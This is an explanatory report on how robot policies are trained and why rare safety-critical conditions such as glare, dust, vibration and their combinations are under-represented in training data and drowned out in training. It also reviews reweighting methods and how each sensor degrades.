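# Covering rare safety-critical conditions in robot training data

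## How robots learn from data, and what makes a condition rare

Many robots now learn from recordings of a task or practice in a simulator, instead of following rules that engineers write by hand. A robot trained this way usually works well in conditions that are common in its training data and less well in conditions that are rare. A condition is any state of the robot or its surroundings that affects its performance, such as glare, airborne dust, a wet floor or a vibrating camera. A condition is safety-critical if a failure in it could injure someone, so a gap in the training data for that condition is a hazard.

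### From camera image to motor command

A delivery robot might carry parcels across a warehouse yard, among forklifts, parked trailers and people on foot. Its camera produces perhaps thirty images a second, each a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. A perception model, which is a neural network trained on labelled images, turns each grid into a short description of the scene, such as a person six metres ahead and moving left, a kerb on the right, and open tarmac between them. That description goes to the policy, the learned program that turns a robot's sensor readings into actions. The policy combines it with the wheel speed, the heading and the position of the loading door, and outputs a target speed and a turning rate. A motor controller converts these into currents for the wheels. The cycle repeats with the next image, and because the robot's movement changes the camera's view,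 an error in one cycle alters what the camera records in the next.

Some robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction ("take this to door 4") and outputs actions directly. These robots have no separate perception model, so engineers have no intermediate list of objects to inspect.

Engineers train policies in two main ways. Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded demonstrations, which often come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through the task by remote control while the robot logs its state and camera images. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains the training step, which is simple. The model receives the state and images from one moment and predicts the next action. The training program compares that prediction with what the operator did and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the difference.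 An operator might drive the yard robot between the doors for several weeks, slowing down for people, until the policy outputs a low speed whenever a person is close.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error against a reward, a number that scores outcomes. The yard robot might earn a point for each delivered parcel and lose a hundred for touching anything. Training searches for the policy π with the highest expected return J(π), where the return is the sum of the rewards over a run, with later rewards counting somewhat less. Early attempts end in collisions, so most of this training happens in simulation. Figure, a humanoid-robot company, trained a walking policy this way, and Lee (2026) reports in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* that the policy then ran on a real robot without changes.

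Under either method the policy's behaviour depends on the situations that training contained, whether an operator drove through them or a simulator generated them.

### When use differs from training

Suppose the operator recorded all those drives between April and June, during office hours. The robot's nominal conditions, meaning the ordinary conditions that supplied most of its training data, are then dry tarmac and a high sun. At half past three in December, the sun is low behind the gate and shines straight into the camera, turning part of the image white. The perception model had no such images in its training data, so it may output open tarmac where a person is standing, and the policy would then maintain the robot's speed. This difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift.

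A robot can also cause the shift itself. If the yard robot drifts half a metre off the line that the operator always drove, no recording shows how to get back, because skilled operators rarely drift. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training data for robot arms and hands, lists recordings of failure and recovery among the kinds of data that are still scarce.

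A robot's operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which it is meant to work. For the yard robot, these might be paved ground, daylight or floodlight, anything up to moderate rain, and people present. Coverage is the extent to which a dataset includes the conditions, and combinations of conditions, that the robot will meet. Problems arise mostly in conditions that are within the operational design domain but missing from the data. For example, the yard robot's owner has declared it fit for December afternoons, but its data include none.

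Coverage has little to do with the size of a dataset. Ten thousand hours of recordings from the same sunny yard could still include none with the sun low in the sky. Ye and colleagues judge that the diversity of robot data often matters more to a policy than the number of recorded runs. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, likewise argues that stationary frames, repeated successes and several edited versions of one behaviour all add volume without necessarily adding experience.

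The owner also can't fix the problem by listing a handful of awkward cases, because much of the risk comes from a long tail of many conditions that are each rare. If two hundred such conditions each turn up in one drive out of ten thousand, about one drive in fifty contains at least one of them. An engineer who records the ten best-known cases has dealt with about a twentieth of those drives.

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) distinguishes two quantities that people often confuse. The "reality gap" is the difference between the simulated and real environments in physics, sensors, motors and system design. The "performance gap" is the difference in how well a given policy performs in each, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|. For safety, the simulation-to-real gap that matters is the loss of performance when a policy trained or tested in simulation runs on a real robot. This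 loss can be small even with a crude simulator, provided that the policy tolerates the differences.

### Four kinds of rarity

"Rare" covers several situations that call for different work.

The simplest case is a rare object in an otherwise ordinary image, such as a mattress that has fallen off a trailer, a loose horse, or a person carrying a sheet of mirrored glass. Someone can identify the missing object, photograph it and add it to the data, but there will always be other odd objects that the data lacks.

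A rare environmental condition, such as low sun, freezing fog or a cloud of cement dust, changes much of the image at once, so even familiar objects look unfamiliar. A dataset with fifty thousand pictures of forklifts may include none of a forklift behind dust, and counting the forklifts would not reveal that gap.

The robot itself can be in a rare state, such as when a camera mount works loose, a joint wears, a lens gets dirty or a battery ages. Aljalbout and colleagues describe how wear alters a robot's stiffness, the play in its joints and its vibration, changes that simulators typically leave out. Few simulators model battery voltage either, although it drops under load and varies with temperature and age, and a lower voltage cuts the torque that the motors can deliver. Recordings can include these states, but they are hard to find afterwards, because the log for a drive may give the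 time, route and destination without recording that a screw was loose. *Physical AI* recommends that documentation for a robot dataset include its calibration history, which would at least let an engineer look for such drives later.

A rare condition can be a combination of common ones. If low sun, wet ground and a pedestrian in dark clothing each occurred in one drive out of twenty, and were independent, all three would coincide in one drive out of eight thousand. In practice winter brings all three, so the true rate could be much higher, and finding it would require counting the drives where they coincide. A dataset can contain hundreds of examples of each condition and none of all three together. The same can happen when a robot grips an object. *FailureGen* (2026), which presents a method for multiplying recorded failures, reports that failures can depend on a specific combination of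 motion, object position and contact, and that the less frequent ones may stay under-represented even after many repeated physical runs.

### Why datasets omit rare conditions

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons. Potter points out that robotics has no equivalent stock of good public data, so somebody has to make nearly every recording on purpose. Each hour on a real robot requires hardware, an operator, a reset of the scene after every attempt, maintenance and safety supervision, so people record where the work is convenient. Some companies run halls full of operators who only teleoperate robots, and AgiBot World, a dataset of about a million runs, came from centralised facilities with standard procedures. Such procedures make large collections possible, but they also keep the lighting, the floor and the upkeep of the robots fairly constant.

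Some bad weather is missing from outdoor training data because operators stop recording when it arrives. When hail starts, the operator in the yard goes inside, as the site's safety rules may require, but a robot in service may already be halfway across the yard with a parcel. Other situations are too dangerous to stage. Nobody can ask a pedestrian to step in front of a moving robot a hundred times with the sun in its camera, so a responsible operator won't record the drives from which a robot could learn most about injury.

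Even after recordings are made, Potter believes, only a fraction of teleoperation data ends up useful for training. Large robot datasets hold only or mainly successful runs, according to *COFFAIL* (2026), a dataset of successful and failed runs by a coffee-making robot. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026), a project on learning from robot failures, similarly reports that errors, retries and recoveries are missing. A table by Ye and colleagues supports this. Of its 44 real-robot datasets, two carry failure labels and two others record whether each grasp succeeded. There are exceptions, such as one release with 3,118 runs by trained policies, of which 2,288 failed. These findings concern failed runs, so they are only indirect evidence about weather or dust. The table has columns for arms, hands, tasks and sensors, but none for lighting, weather or wear, so a buyer of robot data could not use it to find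 out how many hours contain glare.

Automatic cleaning can also remove rare events from the data. When Ye and colleagues merged about 10,208 hours of robot data from six families of datasets, their checks for sudden jumps, extreme values and inconsistent positions flagged 135 hours, or 1.3%. Most of the flagged time came from one check, which compares the recorded position of the robot's hand with the position computed from its joint angles. A mismatch can mean a bad recording, but it can also reflect poor calibration, and a bent or worn joint might trigger the same check. The team kept the flagged frames in the release and marked them so that later users can decide whether to use them. *Physical AI* warns against deleting data only because it is irregular, since a spike in a force reading may be a real contact and a stalled gripper a real failure. The peak of a collision may also disappear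 in storage if engineers thin out a fast force signal to match the frame rate of the video.

These omissions are systematic, because the circumstances that keep a moment out of the data, such as bad weather, danger, or a robot in poor repair, are often the ones that make it hazardous. Collecting more hours with the same procedure would therefore mostly add more of what the dataset already has.

### Performance in ordinary conditions

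Learned robots now perform well in nominal conditions. On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, the company's most capable vision-language-action model, according to *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026). In a proof of concept, Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid robots worked on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. They picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in the right containers with 96% success, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). Another model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said performance dropped only slightly when the robots moved to the real line, after a few weeks of additional training, as 宋 (2026) reports in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*.

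The 96% success rate is limited evidence even for ordinary work. Google did not disclose the number of trials, the duration of the task or the pace of the line, as the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) noted in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). Twenty-four successes in 25 attempts and 960 in 1,000 both come to 96%, but the second would be much stronger evidence. Like any average, the figure gives almost no information about rare conditions. If the yard robot failed all five of its crossings into low sun but completed the other 995, its success rate would still be 99.5%.

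Someone who has to make such a robot safe, or to judge whether it is, therefore faces three questions.

- Must every condition be in the training data? A policy that has trained on rain and on dusk may cope with rain at dusk, in which case the list of necessary recordings is far shorter than the list of possible conditions. If it does not cope, the combinations alone put full coverage out of reach.
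- Does targeted collection fill the gaps? This means recording real data on purpose in conditions known or predicted to cause failure. *Physical AI* recommends it for states that are rare but consequential. How much it improves a robot, and at what cost, is a matter for measurement.
- Does simulation fill them? A simulator can put the sun at any height and a pedestrian in front of any robot without hurting anyone, and Google already offers a model, Gemini 4 Argon, that generates simulated training data from real scenes. Aljalbout and colleagues hold that an exact copy of reality is neither achievable in practice nor necessary for a policy to transfer. Whether that holds for dust on a lens or a loose camera mount depends on how closely the simulator reproduces the particular effect that makes the robot fail.

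## How rare examples are drowned out in training, and what reweighting recovers

A model can score well on average and still fail every time in one rare condition. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over the dataset, where the loss for each example is a number that grows with the error in the model's output. A condition with probability p contributes only about p times its own loss to that average, so a rare condition has little effect on training.

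Suppose one frame in 10,000 from the yard robot's camera has the low sun in it. The perception model has a loss of 0.05 on ordinary frames and 1 on every low-sun frame, where it misses people completely. Its average loss is then 0.0501. Reducing the low-sun loss to 0.05 would bring the average down to 0.05, but so would cutting the loss on ordinary frames by 0.2%, and training to minimize the average loss does not favor the low-sun repair.

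In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) give the example of a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road facing oncoming traffic. This scene is so rare that a car could fail at it every time and still have a long average time between failures. They also point out that ordinary driving data allow shortcuts. A model may learn to stop because the cars around it stop, which fails when its own car is the first to reach the obstacle.

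A rare condition's small contribution to each training step often doesn't add up, even over a long training run. According to two mathematical analyses, this is because ordinary examples add random noise to each step, and the noise can be much larger than the rare condition's contribution.

### Liu and Feng's theorem

The training program adjusts the model's parameters using a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would improve the model fastest. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset at every step would take too long, so the program estimates it from a small random batch. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), Liu and Feng asked how noisy that estimate becomes when only rare, safety-critical examples carry useful information.

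They compare two estimates made from the same n random examples. The ordinary estimate averages the gradient Y over all of them. The filtered estimate sets Y to zero for every example that is not safety-critical and then takes the average. The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- Ordinary examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average. Their individual contributions can be large, but they cancel out: E[Y · 1(ordinary)] = 0.
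- The size of the gradient is unrelated to whether an example is critical. For each parameter k, E[Y_k² · 1(critical)] = p · E[Y_k²], where p is the probability of a critical example.

Under the first assumption, both estimates have the same expected value. With the second, the variance of the ordinary estimate is at least 1/p times the variance of the filtered one. This bound holds because the filtered variance for a single draw, p·E[Y²] − E[Y]², cannot exceed p·(E[Y²] − E[Y]²), which is p times the ordinary variance.

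For a critical event with a probability of one in a million, the ordinary estimate has at least a million times the variance, or a thousand times the standard deviation. With batches of 1,000 examples, about one batch in a thousand would contain such an event. The other 999 would change the model's parameters without teaching it anything about the event.

Liu and Feng's bound on the variance grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the event's probability, so an event that is ten times rarer raises the bound tenfold. They describe this growth as exponential in rarity because they define rarity as a logarithm, r = −log₁₀ p, which makes 1/p equal to 10^r.

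The two assumptions are hard to satisfy at the same time. Early in training, the parameters are close to random, so critical and ordinary examples may well produce gradients of similar size, and Liu and Feng defend the second assumption mainly for this stage. But the first assumption is least plausible then, because the model learns most of what it learns early on from ordinary examples. Late in training, the model has little left to learn from ordinary examples, which makes the first assumption more plausible. The second becomes less plausible, because a critical example that the model still gets wrong probably produces an unusually large gradient. If its squared gradient were a hundred times the usual size, the variance ratio for a one-in-a-million event would be closer to ten thousand than a million. Liu and Feng say that both assumptions keep the theory clean and need not hold exactly.

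Filtering also creates no new examples. If an event has probability p, even with a perfect filter it takes about 1/p draws to see it once. Without filtering, the useful part of the average gradient is proportional to p, while the noise shrinks only as 1/√n over n draws, so it takes roughly 1/p² draws for the useful part to exceed the noise. For a one-in-a-million event, that is a trillion draws, compared with a million with perfect filtering.

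### From one rare condition to a long tail

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua reach the same 1/p² result in a different way in a companion essay, *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), and extend it to a whole tail of rare cases. They construct an artificial dataset in which 90% of the examples are of one common type with two equally correct answers, as when a driver can pass an obstacle on either side. Each of these examples is labeled with one of the two answers at random. The other 10% consists of many rare cases, each with a single correct answer. They train a small neural network by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, which here adjusts the network's parameters after each example.

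The derivation follows one rare case with probability p over T training steps:

1. The case appears about pT times. Each appearance pushes the relevant parameter in the same direction, so the signal grows as pT.
2. The common examples push the same parameter back and forth, because their recorded answers are random. In a problem with d input dimensions, each push has a size of about 1/√d along any one direction. The pushes add up like a random walk, so the noise grows as √(T/d).
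3. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore p√(Td). It must reach about 1 before the network can learn the case reliably, which requires T of order 1/(d p²).

With p at one in a million and d at 1,000, the network needs about a billion steps, during which the case appears a thousand times. The formula matters only when p is smaller than 1/d, because for more frequent cases it gives fewer than 1/p steps, the expected wait for a single appearance.

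To describe the whole tail, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use a Zipf distribution, in which the probability of the case ranked i by frequency is proportional to i^(−β), with β above 1. A smaller β means a heavier tail. If the network has learned every case up to rank i, its remaining error ε is the total probability of all the rarer cases, which is proportional to i^(1−β). The rarest case learned so far then has a probability proportional to ε^(β/(β−1)). Substituting this for p in the formula for T gives

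T ∝ 1/(d · ε^(2β/(β−1))), or equivalently ε ∝ T^(−(β−1)/(2β)).

The exponent (β−1)/(2β) determines how fast the error falls as data is added. For β = 2 the exponent is 1/4, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data, and reducing it a hundredfold takes 10⁸ times as much. For β = 1.25 the exponent is 0.1, so halving the error takes 1,024 times as much data, and reducing it a hundredfold takes 10²⁰ times as much.

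Some of this slowness would remain without noise. If the network could learn each case from its first appearance, after about 1/p steps, the same algebra would give an exponent of (β−1)/β, twice the exponent with noise. This is 0.5 for β = 2 and 0.2 for β = 1.25. At β = 1.25, a hundredfold reduction would still take 10¹⁰ times as much data, because most of the remaining cases would not have appeared yet.

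### How far the scaling argument holds

In their construction, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua allow the correct answers for the rare cases to be independent random choices, so learning one case doesn't help the network with the next. Real conditions are usually related. A robot that has learned to recognise people against low sun at the gate has probably learned something useful about low sun at door 4. The result is therefore best read as a worst case, for conditions that have nothing in common. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deep networks would do even worse than their small one, but they don't prove it.

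Both men work for Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and the companion essay recommends a remedy that Mobileye has developed. This is a reason to check the evidence they cite for the algebra, though it does not affect the algebra itself. They write that the "Chinchilla law" for language models has an exponent below 0.1, which would match a heavy tail with β = 1.25.

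The name refers to work by Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 language models and fitted this formula to their losses:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The data exponent is 0.28, nearly three times Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's figure. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph, found that the original formula fitted them poorly, and obtained a data exponent of 0.37. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's figure is close to an older result by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), who reported exponents of 0.095 for data, 0.076 for parameters and 0.050 for computation in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*.

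The choice of exponent changes the data requirement enormously.

| Source | Data exponent | Extra data for a hundredfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.095 | about 10²¹ times |
| Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua | 0.1 | 10²⁰ times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.28 | about 14 million times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.37 | about 250,000 times |

The rows measure slightly different things. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the total loss, whereas the two later fits first subtract a floor (1.69 or 1.82) that more data cannot remove, so their exponents describe only the loss above it. All the fits are for text prediction, so none measures how robots learn.

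The corrected figure agrees better with the theory than the one Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua chose. Their formula gives 0.25, close to 0.28, for β = 2, which they describe as a moderate tail like that of natural language. Agreement on one number is weak support, however, because other theories also produce slow learning. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict the data exponent from how quickly the correlation between words fades with distance and how much each additional word of context helps to predict the next word. They do not assume that noise drowns out rare cases, yet their predictions closely matched the learning curves of models they trained on two collections of text.

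Even the smaller multipliers are out of reach for most robot projects. If the yard robot's owner had 1,000 hours of recordings, 250,000 times as much would be 250 million hours. The figure of 10²⁰ was wrong, but the argument against simply recording more of the same still holds.

### Oversampling and loss weighting

Oversampling and loss weighting both increase the influence of rare examples on training. Oversampling draws them more often than they occur in the data. Loss weighting draws them at their natural rate but multiplies their loss by a factor above 1. On average, the two methods have the same effect on the gradient, but weighting produces occasional very large steps, while oversampling spreads the same influence over many smaller ones.

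Suppose the owner has 10,000 recorded drives, ten of them into low sun, and wants low sun to supply a tenth of the training signal. Each of the ten drives must then count about 111 times as much as an ordinary one. This raises the effective p a hundredfold, but the yard robot still has only ten low-sun drives to learn from. They may all show the same forklift, the same operator and a dry lens, and a large network can memorise them without learning to see people against the sun. If an annotator mislabelled one of the ten, that error supplies 1% of the training signal.

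Liu and Feng put the practical limit of such rebalancing at imbalances of around a thousand to one. They note that the imbalance in safety-critical perception for self-driving cars often exceeds a million to one.

Oversampling can fail at far milder ratios in robot-arm training. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Majority*, made the number of demonstrations unequal across ten simulated tasks. The most common task, placing a bowl on a plate, kept 46, and the rarest, putting a wine bottle on a rack, kept five. They then fine-tuned MiniVLA, a small vision-language-action model, on the 154 demonstrations and tested it about 90 times on each task.

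Without oversampling, the policy succeeded in 26.5% of runs. Zhu and colleagues oversampled the rarer tasks by drawing each task with a probability proportional to n^q, where n is its number of demonstrations and a smaller q makes the probabilities more equal. The success rate was 25.1% with q at either 0.75 or 0.5, and 27.1% with q at 0.25. Even a q of 0.25, which reduced the ratio between the most common and rarest tasks from about 9 to 1 to less than 2 to 1, made no difference distinguishable from chance.

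To find out what the policy lacked, Zhu and colleagues trained a second one on a nearly balanced set of 435 demonstrations and compared where the two failed. On the seven rarer tasks, the policy trained on unequal data was four times as likely as the second policy to fail while moving towards the object, but only 1.6 times as likely to fail after reaching it. When the task was to put a bowl on a cabinet, the policy failed on the approach in 10% of runs with balanced data and 93% with unequal data. They conclude that scarce data mainly damage the policy's spatial reasoning. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because some failure rates after reaching the object were already high with balanced data. For example, the policy trained on balanced data failed in about 88% of the runs in which it had reached the wine bottle that belonged on the rack.

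Their remedy adds varied examples rather than repeating existing ones. They took the approach movement from demonstrations of common tasks, replaced the object in the images with one from a rare task, and labelled the result with an instruction to approach that object. With six such additions per task, success rose to 36.1%, but with nine it was only 32.0%, perhaps because the additions contain no grasping or placing. On a real arm with six tasks and four to 20 demonstrations of each, the method raised success from 39.1% to 54.1%. With 120 runs per policy, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 27 percentage points.

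Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the simulated comparison in *Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for Long-Tailed Robotic Policies*, with the same model and demonstration counts. Their baseline succeeded in 40.8% of runs and the method of Zhu and colleagues in 44.8%, a gain of four points, compared with almost ten in the original study. The two studies' baselines differ by more than either gain, so success rates from separate laboratories are not directly comparable.

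Chen and colleagues also tested what a policy does when it has learned a rare task poorly. They placed one object to the left of a container and another to the right, and gave the policy up to twenty times as many demonstrations with the left one. As the imbalance grew, the policy increasingly moved left when asked for the right-hand object. Hiding the relevant part of the image strengthened this tendency, and making the right-hand object the common one reversed it. If the same happens outdoors, a yard robot that can't make out a person in the glare would keep driving, as it does on most days.

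Chen and colleagues' own method hides the parts of each image that matter most to the task and trains the policy on the resulting change in its output, giving more weight to rarer tasks. Its success rate was 53.0%, close to the 57.2% of a policy trained on balanced data. On the rarest task, success rose only from zero to 2.4%. These results concern rare tasks, whereas the yard robot has a common task in rare surroundings. One of their tests was closer to that case, keeping the task fixed and varying the other objects in the scene. The average gain was smaller, at about three percentage points in simulation (to 37.6%) and about six on a real robot (to 34.3%). The test did not vary lighting, dust or vibration.

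### Training for the worst group

Oversampling requires someone to choose the weights. Worst-group optimisation sets them automatically. An engineer divides the data into groups, and the training program minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters and L_g is the average loss in group g. The rarity p does not appear in this formula, so a group with a thousandth of the data counts as much as any other. Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Mix*, used a version of this method to decide how much of each source to include when training on large collections of robot data.

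Plain worst-group training is vulnerable to noise, which *ProMix* (Sima, Xue and Guo, 2026) illustrates with two groups. Group A consists of erratic demonstrations on which no policy can get below a loss of 0.90. Group B has a loss of 0.60 but could reach 0.20. Worst-group training puts all its weight on A, where the loss cannot improve. The remedy is to train a reference model on an even mixture first, then base the weights on excess loss, which is the amount by which the new model's loss exceeds the reference model's. The reference model has a loss of 0.90 on A and 0.50 on B, so the excess is zero for A and 0.10 for B, and the weight moves to B.

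Sima and colleagues tested this on 9,500 recorded episodes in seven groups, each combining a type of robot with a type of task. They measured success on real robots.

| Weighting of the groups | Average success | Success in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 64.1% | 47.2% |
| Equal | 68.4% | 51.4% |
| Plain worst-group | 72.4% | 54.2% |
| Excess loss, without a limit on concentration | 73.8% | 48.7% |
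| Excess loss, with a limit on concentration | 76.2% | 68.5% |

The limit in the last row is an extra term in the formula that penalises very uneven weights. Without it, nearly all the weight collapsed onto one group, and the worst group did worse than under equal weighting. With it, the worst group gained 17 percentage points and the average also rose, so protecting weak groups did not hurt the others here.

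The smallest group had 368 episodes, about a thirteenth as many as the largest, so the experiment gives no information about a condition with only five episodes. Five examples are also too few to measure a group's performance reliably. A model that fails in 20% of low-sun frames has a one-in-three chance of getting all five independent frames right, and the group would then appear to need no extra weight. The network may also memorise the five frames, bringing their training loss close to zero while it still fails in the yard.

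The excess-loss version can also overlook safety-critical conditions that the reference model never learned. If the reference model never learned to handle low sun, its loss there is high. The new model starts out equally bad, so its excess loss is close to zero and the method treats low sun like unlearnable noise. Sima and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a reference model that is reasonably competent in every group. That is least likely for conditions that are almost absent from the data.

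### Scenario boosting

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose an objective that combines a maximum with an average. They start from boosting, an older technique that repeatedly finds the examples a model gets wrong and increases their weight. Taken to its limit, boosting minimises the largest loss on any single example. One mislabelled image is then enough to derail training, and the technique can only reuse examples that are already in the dataset. Their alternative, scenario boosting, takes the maximum over named scenarios and averages the loss within each:

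min over θ of max over s of E[loss on examples from G(s)]

Here, s is a description such as "pedestrian in front of low sun", and G(s) is a source of many variations on it, either real recordings or generated video. Mobileye's retrieval tool, Meteor, proposes the descriptions and gathers the variations. A scenario counts as a genuine failure only if the model's average loss across those variations is clearly higher than its overall average loss. If G(s) supplies 500 images and one is mislabelled, that image has only 1/500 of the weight in the scenario's average.

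This deals with isolated labelling errors but not with systematic ones. If automatic labelling software also misses people in glare, most labels in the low-sun scenario will be wrong in the same way, and averaging will preserve the error. The formula also has no reference model, so a scenario that is too hard for any camera, such as very dense fog, could remain the maximum indefinitely, as group A did in the example from Sima and colleagues.

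For very rare scenarios, the method relies on G(s) to supply the missing variety, so its value depends on whether the additional recordings or generated images resemble what the robot will meet. The method also covers only failures that a person or software can describe in words. A description such as "partly hidden pedestrian" can retrieve matching video, but a slightly loose camera mount may leave no visible sign to search for. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua show examples of scenarios the tool found, but they do not publish error rates from before and after training on them.

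## What glare, dust and vibration do to trained robots, and how far they generalise

Glare removes detail from a robot's camera images, dust can add false obstacles to its sensor data, and vibration can leave a camera pointing slightly the wrong way long after the shaking has stopped. A policy may handle one of these conditions without any training for it and fail almost every time under another.

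### Glare and low light

A camera pixel measures the light that reaches it during the exposure, up to a maximum, which an ordinary 8-bit image stores as 255. A pixel that reaches this maximum is saturated. Two surfaces that both saturate their pixels get the same value, so the edge between them disappears and no later processing can restore it. A shorter exposure keeps the bright area below the maximum but darkens everything else. Suppose the yard robot's camera can capture a brightness range of 1,000 to 1 in one exposure, and the sky beside the low sun is 50,000 times as bright as the dark coat of a person at the gate. No exposure setting can capture both. Some sunlight also scatters inside the lens, especially a dirty one, and spreads a pale haze over parts of the image far from the sun.

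Dim light is easier to handle, because the camera can often compensate for it. In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, Cowling (2026) trained four policies on the same 50 demonstrations of a real arm putting a green ball into a basket. Each policy made ten attempts at about 520 lux, ordinary indoor lighting, and ten at about 45 lux. The policies succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts in normal light and 19 of 40 in low light. The average brightness of the images fell by only 3% on the front camera and 19% on the wrist camera, probably because both cameras adjusted their exposure automatically. The policies therefore received hardly any dark images, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would handle such images. With only 40 attempts in each condition, a real drop of ten percentage points in the success rate is also possible.

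Another real-robot test, *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), had a very different result. This benchmark places the robot in a lit enclosure. Switching off the enclosure's lights cut the number of times that ACT, a small policy, folded a towel successfully from nine in 15 attempts to one in 15. Physical Intelligence's larger model, π0.5, was less affected but still did worse on all three tasks with the lights off. In Cowling's test of four policies, ACT had only one fewer success in low light than in normal light. The two tests used different tasks and cameras, so a lux reading poorly describes the condition a policy faces. Cowling recommends recording the camera's settings and comparing the brightness and colour of its images with those in the training data.

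Neither experiment tested glare. Automatic exposure helps when the whole scene gets darker, but with the sun in view, it still loses detail in either the bright or the dark parts of the image. The closest real-robot test is in *RobustVLA*, where Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) added a neon light to a tabletop scene. They describe the resulting change as severe and list it among the reasons policies trained on 25 demonstrations failed.

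### Dust

A lidar measures distance by timing the echo of a laser pulse. An echo from a person 12 metres away arrives after about 80 nanoseconds. A dust cloud at 6 metres reflects some of the light back after 40 nanoseconds, so the lidar's point cloud (its set of measured 3D points) contains a surface where there is only dust. The dust also weakens the rest of the pulse on its way to the person and again on its way back.

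*Modelling of LIDAR sensor disturbances by solid airborne particles* (2021) reports both effects in controlled tests. The researchers released clouds of flour, cement and calcium carbonate in front of an automotive lidar. A cloud 6 metres from the sensor produced false points and made the echoes from the car and truck in the scene fewer and weaker. The false echoes weakened as the cloud moved further away.

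Many lidars let the engineer choose which echo of each pulse to keep. In construction-site tests for *Autoware in Construction* (2026), a vehicle raised a dense cloud of dust in front of traffic cones and a mannequin. When the lidar kept the strongest echo, nearby dust dominated the point cloud. When it kept the last echo, the points from dust, and from the ground behind it, mostly had an intensity of 1 or less on the sensor's scale, while the cones and the mannequin gave much stronger echoes. A filter can therefore remove many dust points by their low intensity, although the threshold doesn't carry over directly to another lidar. The filter might also remove an object that reflects little light, such as a person in dark clothing, so detecting the mannequin isn't enough to show that the filter is safe.

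False obstacles and missed ones have different consequences. In a tunnel test reported in *Hybrid Aerial-Ground Vehicle Autonomy in GPS-denied Environments* (2024), the vehicle treated dust as an obstacle because it looked like a wall. This is inconvenient but usually safe if the vehicle can stop where it is. *Efficient Real-time Smoke Filtration with 3D LiDAR for Search and Rescue* (2023) reports that smoke and dust can also cause a complete loss of lidar data. A robot whose software treats a missing echo as free space would then keep driving.

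Cameras can't see through dense dust, and dust that settles on a lens stays there after the cloud has gone. It blurs the same part of every image and scatters sunlight, so a yard robot that crossed a dust cloud at noon could have worse glare later that afternoon.

### Vibration

Vibration blurs an image because the camera turns during the exposure. Suppose the yard robot's camera has a focal length of 600 pixels and shakes by half a degree either way, 20 times a second. The image then swings about 5 pixels to each side. During a 10-millisecond exposure it can move about 6 pixels, enough to smear the legs of a distant person. Shortening the exposure to 1 millisecond keeps the movement below one pixel. At dusk, however, automatic exposure might keep the shutter open for 20 milliseconds to brighten the image, which would increase the blur to about 10 pixels.

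Vibration also disturbs the inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. Software adds up these measurements to estimate how the robot has moved, so small errors accumulate. A constant acceleration error of 0.1 m/s² becomes a position error of ½ × 0.1 × 10² = 5 metres after ten seconds. If the sensor samples too slowly, vibration can look like real movement in the readings, even though it pushes equally in both directions and should cancel out. For example, a sensor that takes 200 readings a second records a 199-hertz vibration as a 1-hertz one.

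*Improved Visual-Inertial Localization for Low-cost Rescue Robots* (2020) reports that, on a tracked robot, a RealSense inertial sensor produced more noise and more unexpected spikes than an Xsens one. Bumps and falls could then cause errors in the robot's estimated speed and position. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (2025) found that vibration from a drone's motors and propellers would make its estimate of its own movement unusable. The drone therefore carries its camera and inertial sensor on the battery case, which soft 3D-printed blocks separate from the body. When a mechanical fix like this works, there is no need to collect training data for the condition.

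Vibration can also distort lidar data, because the lidar moves during the fraction of a second it takes to collect one scan. *Vibration-aware Lidar-Inertial Odometry based on Point-wise Post-Undistortion Uncertainty* (2025) describes tests with the sensors on a platform that moved up and down once a second, pitched twice a second, rolled three times a second, or did all three together, with five trials of each. The platform always returned to its starting position, so any net movement in the final estimate was an error. These slow, large motions resemble driving over rough ground more than motor vibration.

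Vibration can loosen a camera mount. The images stay sharp, but the robot maps each pixel to the wrong direction. If the camera has turned by two degrees, a person 6 metres away appears about 21 centimetres from their true position.

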